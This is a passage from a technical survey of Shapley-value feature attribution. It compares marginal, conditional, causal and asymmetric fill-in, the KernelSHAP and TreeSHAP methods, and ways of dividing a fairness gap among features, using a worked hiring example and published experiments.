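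Software can also set the comparison group without the user noticing. ModelOriented, which publishes the kernelshap package for the statistical language R, made background data optional in August 2024. If the user supplies none, the package takes a random sample of 200 rows from the data to be explained, or all of the rows if there are between 50 and 200. In the hiring example, an analyst who used this default to explain only the invited applicants would be comparing them with each other, and every attribution would be zero.

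The number of background records also affects how precise an attribution is. In *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) note that the mean squared error of marginal attributions is typically inversely proportional to that number. With 100 randomly chosen applicants, the estimated average prediction has a standard error of 0.05, so B's attribution would usually fall between 0.4 and 0.6 rather than equal exactly 0.5. With 1,000 applicants, the range narrows to about 0.47 to 0.53. The SHAP documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 records for tree models, and ModelOriented describes 50 to 500 as typical.

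### What KernelSHAP computes

KernelSHAP assumes that features are independent, which lets it replace the conditional fill-in in SHAP's definition with marginal fill-in. Lundberg and Lee add that if the model is also linear, using a single record of average values gives the same answer as averaging over many draws.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) describe how KernelSHAP calculates a coalition's worth in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. For each coalition, it takes rows from the training data, overwrites the coalition's columns with the person's values, and averages the model's predictions. They warn that the results can be very wrong as estimates of the conditional values, even for linear models. In the hiring model, which is linear, KernelSHAP would give A an attribution of 0, while the conditional value is 0.2. Using more background records and sampled coalitions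 would not correct this error, because the estimate would converge to 0.

Whether this is an error depends on which game the method is meant to approximate. Bordt and von Luxburg describe KernelSHAP as an approximation of the marginal game, and it is a sound method for that game.

The user's settings can also change the game. The SHAP documentation explains that KernelSHAP simulates a missing feature by replacing it with values from the background data, and suggests using a single reference record for larger problems. With one record, the calculation becomes single-baseline fill-in. Since version 0.47, KernelSHAP has also selected the top ten features by default, which gives the rest an attribution of zero. In a model with 30 columns, a protected attribute could get zero because of this setting rather than because of the model.

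### What TreeSHAP computes

A decision tree sorts each record through a series of splits, such as "is income below 30,000?", until the record reaches a leaf, an end point with a fixed prediction. Many models used in lending and medicine add up or average the predictions of hundreds of such trees. TreeSHAP is a fast method for computing Shapley values for these models, and its two versions use different games.

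The software's "interventional" version uses background data and estimates the marginal game. The path-dependent version uses counts of training records stored in the tree instead of background data. To find the worth of a coalition, it starts at the top of the tree and follows the person's own branch at each split on a known feature. When it reaches a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the shares of training records that went each way.

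The path-dependent version was originally meant to estimate conditional Shapley values, and Kumar and colleagues classify it as a conditional method. Filom and colleagues show that, in general, it estimates neither the conditional nor the marginal game, even with very large datasets. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) traces the problem to an implicit assumption that the features used for splitting are independent of the others. Lundberg told Sundararajan and Najmi that the method assumes the features follow "the distribution generated by the tree".

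The hiring model shows what this means in practice. One tree that computes it has a single split, on B. Another splits on A first and then on B in both branches, with the same predictions for every applicant. For the applicant with A = 1 and B = 1, the path-dependent method gives:

| Tree | Worth of {A} | Attribution of A | Attribution of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits on B only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
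| Splits on A, then B | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

In the first tree, all the training records reach the split on B, and half of them have B = 1. In the second, the method follows the branch for A = 1 before it reaches the split on B, and 90% of the records in that branch have B = 1. The weights for an absent feature therefore reflect a known feature's value if the absent feature comes below the known one in the tree, but not if it comes above. The first tree happens to give the marginal result and the second gives the conditional one, but a larger tree can mix the two within a single attribution.

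Both trees are plausible. Random forests usually consider only a random selection of features at each split, so some trees would have to start with A. If a forest had equal numbers of the two trees, A would get 0.1 and B would get 0.4. Marginal fill-in gives 0 to A and 0.5 to B for both trees, because it depends only on the predictions.

Filom and colleagues construct two trees that compute the same function, yet path-dependent TreeSHAP ranks their features differently. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) describes two trees with identical predictions in which the same feature gets a positive attribution in one and a negative attribution in the other. This is a serious defect for an audit because a developer could rebuild the model to change the apparent influence of a protected attribute without changing any decisions.

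Analysts may not know which version they have used. According to its documentation, SHAP now runs the marginal version if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent version otherwise. The shapiq package uses the path-dependent version by default. The path-dependent version is popular partly because it is fast, whereas the running time of the marginal version grows in proportion to the number of background records. Filom and colleagues offer a faster way to calculate marginal attributions for models such as CatBoost, whose trees use the same split across each level. Their algorithm calculates the attributions for every leaf in advance, using the whole training set, and then looks them up.

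### Estimating conditional distributions

Marginal fill-in requires only a set of records. Kumar and colleagues point out that conditional fill-in requires a separate distribution of the absent features for each of the 2^d coalitions.

The simplest estimate, described by Sundararajan and Najmi, averages the model's predictions over the records in the dataset that match the person on all the known features. This works well in the hiring example, where 500 of the 1,000 applicants have A = 1, but matches quickly become scarce as more features are known. If ten yes-or-no features are independent and evenly split, a dataset of 10,000 people contains only about ten who match a given person on all of them.

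Features with unique values cause a worse problem. Suppose the hiring data include an application number, C, which is unrelated to A and B and which the model ignores. Only the applicant's own record matches her on C, so every coalition that contains C has an estimated worth of 1. The estimated attributions are then 0.13 for A, 0.18 for B and 0.18 for C, so the application number appears to matter as much as B, the only feature the model uses. With the true conditional distribution, C's attribution would be zero, because C is unrelated to the other features.

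If each of a person's feature values is unique in the data, the procedure gives every feature the same attribution, whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi found this in data on 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model used three of ten features, but the conditional estimates also gave nonzero attributions to the other seven. After they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features got identical attributions. They tried to reduce the problem by counting values within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations as matches. The two settings gave different attributions, and the researchers saw no clear way to decide how much smoothing to use.

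Other methods assume a shape for the distribution, and Chen, Janizek and colleagues list several. One option is to treat the features as jointly normal, so that the analyst needs only their means, variances and correlations. For two features, the expected value of B given A = a is then

E[B | A = a] = μ_B + ρ (σ_B / σ_A)(a − μ_A)

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations and ρ is the correlation. In the hiring data both means and both standard deviations are 0.5, and ρ is 0.8, so the formula gives 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9 for A = 1. This is the right average, but the individual draws would include values of B such as 0.7, which no applicant has. Here that does little harm because the model is linear. A model with sharp thresholds might respond to such values in ways that have no bearing on real applicants.

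A Gaussian copula is more flexible because it lets each feature keep its own distribution and assumes normality only in the links between features. Researchers have also trained autoencoders, a type of neural network, to generate plausible values for the missing features. Chau and colleagues object that this can require retraining the network for every coalition, which is often harder than training the model the analyst wants to explain. They also cite evidence that both the normal-based methods and the neural networks can generate records unlike any in the data, which conditional fill-in should prevent.

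Conditional attributions also become noisier when analysts use fewer draws to save computation. The conditional distribution depends on the known values, so the analyst needs new draws for each person as well as for each coalition. With 1,000 applicants and 100 draws each, a single coalition requires 100,000 draws, whereas marginal fill-in can use the same 100 background records for everyone. In simulations with a linear model and three normally distributed features, Chen, Janizek and colleagues found that estimates of the conditional values were exact from the start when the features were independent, but converged more slowly as correlations rose. Conditional estimates are thus least stable when there are strong proxies, which is also when they differ most from marginal ones.

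For kernel methods, Chau and colleagues estimate the average prediction directly instead of first estimating a whole distribution and sampling from it. This removes the noise from sampling, but the analyst still has to choose how strongly to smooth the data. For other models, drawing more samples can't correct an unsuitable assumption about how the features are related. For example, if an analyst estimated that 80% of applicants with A = 1 were club members when the true figure is 90%, the attribution of A would be 0.15 instead of 0.2.

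## Which treatment of absent features answers which question?

The hiring model ignores the protected attribute A, yet conditional fill-in gives A an attribution of 0.2. Researchers disagree about whether this number is a mistake. Some want an attribution to describe how the model uses its inputs, and others want it to describe how the prediction depends on the information in each feature.

### The case for marginal fill-in

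Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend marginal fill-in on causal grounds. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the model. The characteristics may influence each other in unknown ways, but to measure what one number contributes to the output, an analyst should change it without changing the others, as marginal fill-in does. This requires only the causal knowledge that a model's inputs determine its output.

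On this view, conditional fill-in counts evidence about the prediction as influence on it. Learning that A = 1 raises the expected prediction from 0.5 to 0.9 only because it suggests that B = 1, and B is the input that produces the invitation. Lundberg and Lee adopted marginal fill-in only as an approximation, but Janzing and colleagues think it is the right quantity and that attempts to "improve" it with conditional estimates are flawed.

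They also tested both rules on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone sensor readings. They took a feature's true contribution to be its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, and marginal attributions came closer to this figure. That result was almost guaranteed, because for a linear model this figure is the marginal Shapley value. Aas and colleagues, who favour conditional fill-in, ran simulations with the opposite bias, measuring accuracy against the true conditional values. KernelSHAP did well when features were independent but was less accurate than their own methods when features were correlated. Neither set of results can show which quantity an analyst should want.

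Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, add that conditional fill-in can hide discrimination. They imagine a moving company where 90% of applicants are men, half of all applicants can lift heavy loads, and everyone who can lift is a man. These are the attributions for a man who can lift, under two possible hiring models:

| Model | Total to divide | Marginal: sex, lifting | Conditional: sex, lifting |
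|---|---|---|---|
| Hires every man | 0.10 | 0.10, 0 | 0.05, 0.05 |
| Hires men who can lift | 0.50 | 0.05, 0.45 | 0.03, 0.47 |

The model that hires every man uses only sex, but conditional fill-in gives lifting half the credit, because knowing that an applicant can lift reveals that he is a man. Merrick and Taly prove that marginal fill-in never credits a feature that the model ignores. Replacing a background value of such a feature with the person's own value leaves the output unchanged, so the feature's marginal contributions are all zero.

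They also acknowledge a weakness of marginal fill-in. The model that hires men who can lift requires both characteristics, yet sex gets only 0.05, because most applicants are men and being a man hardly distinguishes this applicant from the average. Merrick and Taly recommend choosing a comparison group to suit the question. If the analyst compares him with a woman who can't lift, sex and lifting get 0.5 each. In a lending model, they examined a rejected applicant with a high income. When they compared her with all applicants, her credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each got an attribution of about zero. When they compared her only with accepted applicants, these features got 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03, out of a total of about 0.23.

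### The problem of impossible inputs

Marginal fill-in combines one person's values for the known features with someone else's values for the absent ones, so the result may not describe any real person. *Asymmetric Shapley values* gives a census example in which the procedure can create a husband who has never married.

Kumar and colleagues describe a case in which almost every filled-in record is impossible. A dataset contains two independent features, x₁ and x₂, each with a mean of zero, and a third computed as their product, x₃ = x₁x₂. For a person with the values 2, 3 and 6, marginal fill-in finds the worth of {x₁, x₂} by keeping the 2 and the 3 but taking x₃ from other people, which might produce the record (2, 3, 0.5). The training data contained nothing like this record, so the model's output could be almost anything.

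The three models below make identical predictions for every possible record because x₃ always equals x₁x₂. Each predicts 6 for this person and has an average prediction of 0.

| Model | Marginal: x₁, x₂, x₃ | Conditional: x₁, x₂, x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| x₃ | 0, 0, 6 | 1, 1, 4 |
| x₁x₂ | 3, 3, 0 | 1, 1, 4 |
| 101x₃ − 100x₁x₂ | −300, −300, 606 | 1, 1, 4 |

A defender of marginal fill-in can fairly reply that x₃ and x₁x₂ use different columns and that attributions should reflect this. The attributions for 101x₃ − 100x₁x₂ are harder to defend because they reach hundreds of points for a prediction of 6 and depend on how the model would treat records that cannot exist. Kumar and colleagues report that Slack and others exploited this weakness in 2020. They built models that discriminate on real records but behave differently on the artificial records that KernelSHAP creates, so the explanations look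 fair.

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) measured how often impossible inputs lead to wrong explanations. They generated 10,000 records with 20 features. In 99% of the records, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A model learned to detect these outliers with 100% accuracy. Because the first five features make these records outliers, a correct explanation should give those features the five largest attributions. Marginal explanations failed this test in a quarter of cases when there was very little noise and in two-thirds when noise was highest. Conditional explanations failed far less often.

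The researchers traced the failures to marginal fill-in, which creates new outliers when it mixes values from different records. This experiment is better evidence than the tests on linear models, since the right answer follows from how the researchers generated the data and doesn't presuppose either rule. However, they knew the exact conditional distributions, which an analyst with real data has to estimate. Chau and colleagues note that common estimators can produce unrealistic records too.

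Aas and colleagues give a more positive reason for conditional fill-in. If someone knows only the features in a coalition and has to guess the model's prediction, the guess with the smallest expected squared error is the conditional average, which is the worth that conditional fill-in assigns to the coalition. Each feature's attribution then measures how much the feature shifts the best available guess. This is a natural definition of what a feature reveals about the prediction, though Janzing and colleagues would say that it doesn't measure the feature's effect on the prediction.

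### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that each rule is right for some purposes. They call marginal attributions "true to the model" because only features the model uses can receive credit, and conditional attributions "true to the data" because they spread credit among correlated features that carry the same information.

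They illustrate the difference with health records from 25,535 people. A linear model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index (BMI) was in the data, but the model did not use it. Marginal fill-in gave BMI zero credit. When the researchers included BMI among the players, conditional fill-in gave it a share of the credit and reduced the shares of the other features. They point out that this could help an auditor detect a model's implicit dependence on a protected attribute that the developer has removed, although simply checking correlations would also work.

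To illustrate being true to the model, Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict loan defaults using data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. For each applicant, they ranked the features by attribution and changed up to ten of them to the average value, one at a time. The predicted odds of default fell much faster when they used the marginal ranking. They conclude that marginal attributions are more useful to an applicant who wants to know what to change.

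This conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The test changes one column and leaves the others alone, as marginal fill-in does, so it favours that rule. A real applicant who earns more may also change her debts and savings. Kumar and colleagues add that even a correct attribution may not tell people which way to change. In their example, the model is f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The average prediction is 0, so a person with x = 1 gets an attribution of +2. That might encourage her to increase x, but any change would lower her score.

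To illustrate being true to the data, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a model that tends to select one gene from each correlated group and leave out the rest. Ranking genes by conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal attributions. A biologist looking for genes to test would not want to discard one merely because the model selected a correlated gene instead.

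Marginal attributions did about as well when the researchers used a different type of model, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. That model took seconds to fit, whereas computing the conditional attributions took six hours. Scientists who want to learn about the data can therefore change either the attribution method or the model. An auditor can't change the model, because she has to assess the one the company uses.

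Frye and colleagues provide more evidence that conditional attributions describe the data. They predicted whether people had taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs, and trained a separate model for each of the 1,024 subsets of those features. The average gain in accuracy from adding a feature closely matched its conditional attribution in the model that used all ten. They show that this should happen whenever a model is close to optimal, because its conditional average given some features is then close to the true probability of the outcome given those features. This also suggests a limitation for audits, because two near-optimal models will have almost the same conditional attributions even if only one of them uses a forbidden column.

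### Causal and asymmetric Shapley values

Neither rule accounts for why features are correlated. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) proposes causal fill-in, in which the values filled in for absent features depend only on the known features that influence them.

Suppose A causes B in the hiring example, perhaps because the club recruits mainly among people with A = 1, and nothing else connects them. Then {A} is worth 0.9 and A gets 0.2, as with conditional fill-in. Heskes and colleagues also divide each attribution into a direct effect, from changing the feature's own column, and an indirect effect, from the resulting changes in other features. Here the whole 0.2 is indirect. If B causes A instead, setting A = 1 has no effect on membership, so {A} is worth 0.5 and A gets 0.

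*Asymmetric Shapley values* keeps conditional fill-in but averages only over orders in which causes join before their effects. If A causes B, A always joins first, so A gets 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and B gets the remaining 0.1.

The attribution of A under each method depends on the causal story as follows, with B always receiving the rest of the 0.5:

| What connects A and B | Marginal | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric |
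|---|---|---|---|---|
| A causes B | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B causes A | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| A hidden factor causes both | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| A and B influence each other | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Heskes and colleagues' main complaint is that marginal and conditional fill-in give the same answer in every row. Their example is a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. The temperature was about 13°C on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals, respectively. Marginal fill-in attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature. But 13°C is cool for October and warm for December, and the season affects the temperature. Asymmetric values gave most of the credit to the season, while causal values gave some to both.

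When A causes B, causal and conditional fill-in give the same result for the hiring model, but their results can differ if a model uses the protected attribute directly. For example, if sex influences lifting ability, conditional fill-in gives sex and lifting 0.05 each for the moving company that hires every man. Causal fill-in gives sex the full 0.10 and lifting nothing, because making someone stronger doesn't change their sex. Causal fill-in can therefore attribute a proxy's effect to its source without hiding direct discrimination, which is a considerable advantage over the other two rules.

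Causal treatments of absent features require the analyst to supply causal knowledge. With a complete causal graph and no hidden common causes, the analyst can draw each absent feature from its distribution given its direct causes. Few people have such a graph, and if there are hidden causes, even a correct graph may not be enough to calculate the effect of an intervention. Heskes and colleagues therefore offer a version in which the analyst only sorts the features into groups, from earlier causes to later effects, and states whether each group's members are correlated because of a hidden common cause or because they influence each other. Asymmetric values need only the ordering, which can be partial. The software package *shapr* (2025) supports both methods, with the user supplying this information. Sarpong and Commey warn that the assumptions needed to interpret attributions causally are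 rarely stated and even more rarely true.

Mistakes about hidden causes matter for fairness. A family's history might explain both a person's ethnicity and neighbourhood. If an analyst attributes the whole correlation between them to this hidden factor, causal fill-in gives ethnicity an attribution of zero in a model that uses only postcode. The zero correctly describes the effect of intervening on ethnicity, but one group may still receive far fewer loans. In the hiring example, the employer invites 90% of applicants with A = 1 and 10% of the others, whichever row of the table is true.

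Asymmetric Shapley values depend on the ordering of the features even when the features don't affect each other. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that outputs 1 if exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is present. When the output is 1, the ordinary Shapley value gives each feature 0.25. If the analyst declares that x₁ causally precedes x₂, x₁ drops to 0 and x₂ rises to 0.5. If x₁ is sex, an analyst who puts it first because nothing else in the data could cause it would report that sex had no influence, even though changing it would reverse every decision.

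Heskes and colleagues still see a role for asymmetric values where events have a clear order in time, since people often blame the root cause of a chain of events. *Asymmetric Shapley values* gives an example of a model that uses census data to predict whether someone earns over $50,000. The ordering requires age, sex, race and native country to join before features such as education, occupation and marital status. Sex had a fairly small conditional attribution but the largest asymmetric one, equal to about 3 percentage points of the model's accuracy. That is a substantial share of what the features could add, since the model was right 85% of the time and always guessing the lower income would have been right 76% of the time. However, this figure measures how well sex predicts income through all the later features, so it includes any effects of a legitimate difference in, say, working hours.

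### Can an irrelevant feature outrank a relevant one?

Huang and Marques-Silva object to the usual value functions for a different reason in *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023). They study models small enough to list every possible input in a table, and compute a coalition's worth by averaging the model's output over the rows that match the coalition's feature values. If every row is equally likely, the features are independent, so marginal and conditional fill-in agree and the objection applies to both.

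Huang and Marques-Silva compared Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing those features at the person's values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, meaning a set that stops being sufficient if any member is removed. Huang and Marques-Silva proved that an irrelevant feature can have a larger Shapley value than a relevant one, and that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero.

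A model with two yes-or-no features, C and D, is enough to show how this happens. It gives a score of 1 to everyone with C = 1. Among people with C = 0, it gives a score of 4 if D = 0 and a score of 0 if D = 1. For a person with C = 1 and D = 1, the worths are:

| Coalition | Average score | Worth if only sufficiency counts |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 1.5 | 0 |
| {C} | 1 | 1 |
| {D} | 0.5 | 0 |
| {C, D} | 1 | 1 |

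C = 1 guarantees this person's score, and D makes no difference to it. But with average scores as worths, C lowers the average by 0.5 if it joins first and raises it by 0.5 if it joins second, so its attribution is 0. D lowers the average by 1 if it joins first and changes nothing if it joins second, so its attribution is −0.5. If D were a protected attribute, the explanation would show it reducing her score, even though she would have received the same score without it.

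In later work, Huang and Marques-Silva kept the Shapley formula but fixed the value function. In one version, a coalition has value 1 if it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise, as in the right-hand column, so C gets 1 and D gets 0. In general, if adding a feature makes an insufficient coalition sufficient, the new coalition must contain a minimal sufficient set that includes the feature, so the feature is relevant. An irrelevant feature therefore never adds value to a coalition, and the null-player axiom gives it zero.

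Defenders of the usual value functions can reply that the attributions are meant to explain why a score differs from the average, not to measure sufficiency, and D = 1 does lower the average score of people whose value of C is unknown. C's attribution is zero because it averages two opposite effects. Merrick and Taly found the same problem in a model of hourly bicycle rentals. For one prediction, the hour of the day had a tiny average attribution, but it had the largest attribution of any feature in over 60% of the comparisons with individual reference records. They recommend reporting the spread of attributions across these comparisons along with the average, which would show that C matters.

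The repaired value function also has drawbacks. It treats a feature that makes a prediction 99% certain the same as one that reveals nothing, and it no longer divides the score, so it cannot show how many points someone lost because of a feature. Its definition of sufficiency also covers every combination of values, including impossible ones. In the hiring example it gives B all the credit and A none, as marginal fill-in does. It works well for checking whether a protected attribute could have changed a particular decision, but poorly for measuring how much the attribute matters across a population.

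### Direct use and proxies

Lawyers and ethicists often distinguish disparate treatment from disparate impact. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes the first as concerning how a decision process works and the second as concerning its outcomes. An employer who rejects people because of their sex engages in disparate treatment, while one whose apparently neutral rule excludes far more women than men may cause disparate impact. A proxy can be involved in either, since an employer might adopt a neutral-looking rule in order to exclude women.

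Marginal fill-in is the best of these rules for testing whether a model uses a protected attribute directly. It always gives zero to an attribute the model ignores, and it doesn't shift credit between correlated features. When the attribution isn't zero, the auditor should check that the model responds to the attribute on realistic records. A simple way, which doesn't require Shapley values, is to change only the protected attribute in each real applicant's record and see which decisions change. In the hiring example, no decisions would change.

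A marginal attribution of zero doesn't rule out discrimination, because a model can reconstruct a protected attribute from other columns. Frye and colleagues showed this by taking a neural network that predicted income from census data and training it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new model made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data, but its marginal attribution for sex was zero. The conditional attributions of the two models were similar. If the original was unfair to women, the new one was almost equally unfair, and an auditor who used only marginal attributions would have missed it.

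Conditional fill-in can reveal that predictions carry information about a protected attribute, but not how it got there. The attribution may be positive because the model uses the attribute, because it uses a proxy, or because a legitimate qualification is more common in one group. Comparing the two rules helps in the hiring example, where a marginal attribution of 0 and a conditional attribution of 0.2 together suggest a proxy. Neither figure proves disparate impact, because that requires comparing groups, not explaining one person's result.

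Ferrara takes another approach to proxies, using the attributions of all the features together. An auditor trains a second model to guess each person's protected attribute from the Shapley values for their prediction. If the second model does better than chance, Ferrara concludes that the original model treats the groups differently. With marginal fill-in, every club member in the hiring example gets +0.5 for B and everyone else gets −0.5. Guessing A = 1 for members and A = 0 for everyone else would be right for 900 of the 1,000 applicants, so the test would detect the proxy even though A's own attribution is always zero. However, any employer who used a job-related qualification that was more common in one group would also fail the test.

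An auditor who allows for such qualifications has to say which ones are acceptable. *Asymmetric Shapley values* shows how to build that judgement into the calculation, using simulated university admissions. In one dataset, the university admitted 62% of men and 38% of women, but only because more women applied to the more competitive department. In a second, the figures were 64% and 36%, and men also benefited from unrecorded recommendations by other men. The researchers treated the choice of department as a legitimate influence and added it before gender. Gender's attribution was then about zero in the first dataset and clearly nonzero in the second, although the admission rates were nearly the same.

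This reverses the causal order, since gender influences the choice of department. In the hiring example, if the employer has a good reason to prefer club members, B should join first and A gets 0. If not, A should join first and gets 0.4. The data are the same in both cases, so the auditor has to decide whether club membership is an acceptable reason for an invitation before she can calculate the protected attribute's share.

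## How can a fairness gap be divided among features?

In the hiring example, marginal fill-in gives the protected attribute A an attribution of zero for every applicant, although the employer invites 90% of one group and 10% of the other. Conditional fill-in exposes that disparity, but it can miss others. In *Beyond Demographic Parity*, Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) describe a model that outputs a single score and ignores group membership. Scores in one group are split evenly between −1 and +1, and scores in the other between −2 and +2. The average is 0 in both groups, so learning a person's group doesn't change her expected score, and both fill-in rules give group membership an attribution of zero for everyone. But if an employer invited everyone who scored above 1.5, half of the second group and nobody in the first would get an interview.

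A small attribution to a protected attribute therefore doesn't show that a model is fair. To find which features a disparity comes from, an auditor can compute Shapley values for the disparity itself.

### A value function for the gap

Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, define a game whose total is the demographic parity gap. Let f(x) be the predicted probability of a positive outcome, a the person's group (0 or 1), and p(a) the fraction of people in that group. They first give each person's prediction a sign and a weight:

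g(x, a) = f(x) × (−1)ᵃ / p(a)

Predictions for group 0 count positively and those for group 1 negatively. Dividing by p(a) corrects for the sizes of the groups, so the average of g over everyone is group 0's average prediction minus group 1's.

For one person, the worth of a coalition S is the average of g when the features in S keep her values and the absent features R come from the background data:

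v(S) = E[g((x_S, X_R), a)]

The sign and weight always follow her true group, even when the calculation overwrites the column that records it. The analyst computes Shapley values for each person in this game and averages them over the dataset. If Φᵢ is the average for feature i, then

Σ Φᵢ = E[f(X) | a = 0] − E[f(X) | a = 1]

This sum rule follows from efficiency. Each person's shares add up to v(N) − v(∅), and the average of v(N) over the dataset is the gap. The average of v(∅) is the overall mean prediction multiplied by p(0)/p(0) − p(1)/p(1), which is zero. The averaged shares therefore add up to the whole gap, with no baseline left over as there is for a single prediction.

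There is also a shortcut. A person's sign and weight are the same for every coalition, so they simply multiply her ordinary attributions. Averaging over the dataset then gives

Φᵢ = E[φᵢ | a = 0] − E[φᵢ | a = 1]

where φᵢ is the ordinary attribution of feature i. An analyst who already has SHAP values for a dataset can divide the gap by averaging them within each group and subtracting. Scott Lundberg used such group differences in SHAP values in a 2020 workshop paper, *Explaining Quantitative Measures of Fairness*, so for demographic parity the two approaches give the same numbers if they use the same fill-in rule.

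For a linear model with marginal fill-in, a feature's share of the gap is its coefficient times the difference between the groups' averages for that feature. If each year of education adds 3 points to a score, and men in the data have one more year on average than women, education accounts for 3 points of the gap.

The total is a gap in average predicted probabilities, which can differ from the gap in decisions. If a model predicts 0.55 for every man and 0.45 for every woman, the total is 0.10, but a lender who approves everyone above 0.50 approves all the men and none of the women. Begley and colleagues point out that their total equals the decision gap for a classifier that approves each person at random with their predicted probability. For a lender with a fixed cut-off, the analyst should let f be the yes-or-no decision instead of the score.

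### The hiring example for groups

The employer's model simply outputs B, club membership. Taking the group with A = 1 first, so that the gap is positive, the total is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. These are the average worths of the coalitions:

| Coalition | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | 0 |
| {A} | 0 | 0.8 |
| {B} | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| {A, B} | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With marginal fill-in, A never changes the worth, so A gets 0 and B gets 0.8. With conditional fill-in, A alone reproduces the entire gap, because the expected prediction is 0.9 for applicants with A = 1 and 0.1 for the rest. B alone also reproduces it. Whichever feature is added first is therefore credited with the whole 0.8, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.4.

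Averaging the attributions within each group gives the same shares. Marginal attributions to B average +0.4 among applicants with A = 1 and −0.4 among the others. Conditional attributions to A and to B both average +0.2 in the first group and −0.2 in the second.

For any model, the conditional worth of {A}, and of every other coalition that includes A, equals the full gap, because averaging the model's expected predictions over all members of a group gives that group's average prediction. The other features can therefore receive credit only when they join before A. With two features, A receives at least half of the gap unless B alone is worth more than the full gap.

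This makes a conditional share hard to use as evidence of direct discrimination. Suppose the employer instead invited everyone with A = 1 and nobody else, so that the gap was 1. Marginal fill-in would give A the whole gap, whereas conditional fill-in would give 0.68 to A and 0.32 to B. A's conditional share is thus 50% of the gap when the model uses only the proxy and 68% when it uses only the protected attribute, while its marginal share rises from 0% to 100%.

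An analyst can also leave A out of the players, perhaps because the model doesn't use it as an input. The gap remains 0.8 because a person's group still determines the sign and weight of her prediction. B is now the only player, so either rule assigns it the whole gap.

Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues (2024), in *On Explaining Unfairness*, object that dividing a disparity among features ignores possible causal relationships between them. Causal fill-in accounts for these relationships, but its result depends on the causal graph. If A causes B, causal fill-in gives each feature 0.4, while asymmetric Shapley values give A the full 0.8. If B causes A, both methods give B the full 0.8. Fragkathoulas and colleagues describe an alternative that divides the gap among causal paths from the protected attribute to the outcome. If A causes B and nothing else connects them, the only path runs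 from A through B to the invitation, and it gets the full 0.8. The analyst then doesn't have to divide the gap between A and B, but she still needs to know the graph.

### An experiment that hid the influence of sex

Begley and colleagues tested their method on Adult, a widely used set of census records. They trained a small neural network on 12 features to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The gap between men's and women's average predictions was 0.193.

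They then trained the network further with a penalty on any change in its output when they switched the recorded sex, much as Frye and colleagues did in the test described earlier. After 200 more batches of data, the output no longer depended on the sex column. More than 98% of predicted outcomes stayed the same, as did the accuracy, and the gap had fallen only to 0.184.

The share of the gap attributed to sex fell to zero, while the shares attributed to marital status and relationship rose. Relationship records a person's role in the household, with values such as "husband" and "wife", so it often reveals sex. Ordinary attributions of accuracy also shifted towards these features, but they don't show whether the change matters for fairness. By attributing the gap itself, an auditor could see that the network had replaced sex with its proxies and that the disparity had barely changed.

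Begley and colleagues argue that developers can't hide unfairness from this method by manipulating individual attributions, because the shares must add up to the gap. This protects only the total, which an auditor could find by subtracting two averages, without any Shapley values. Developers can still manipulate how the gap is divided. For example, moving 5 points of the gap from sex to marital status would make the model look less directly discriminatory with almost no effect on its decisions.

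The shift also depends on the fill-in rule. Begley and colleagues used marginal fill-in because it is more common, though they describe conditional fill-in as more natural. With conditional fill-in and sex among the players, every coalition containing sex would still have the full value of 0.184, so retraining could not have removed the share attributed to sex in this way.

They recommend calculating each feature's share of both accuracy and the gap. In the original network, marital status contributed the most to accuracy and also contributed heavily to the gap. These shares indicate how much accuracy a developer might lose by dropping marital status, but not whether it is a legitimate basis for a prediction, because a feature can predict income well as a result of past discrimination.

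A large share for sex doesn't prove unfairness either. In another of their networks, which they had corrected to reduce the gap, sex and relationship almost exactly offset the effects of marital status and other features on the gap. Removing sex from that network because of its large share could have reopened the gap.

### Gaps in error rates

The same construction works for other fairness criteria. To divide a gap in true positive rates, Begley and colleagues use only people whose actual outcome was positive and replace p(a) with each group's fraction of those people. The shares then add up to the gap, measured as the difference between the groups' average predictions for those people. Using only people whose actual outcome was negative divides the gap in false positive rates in the same way.

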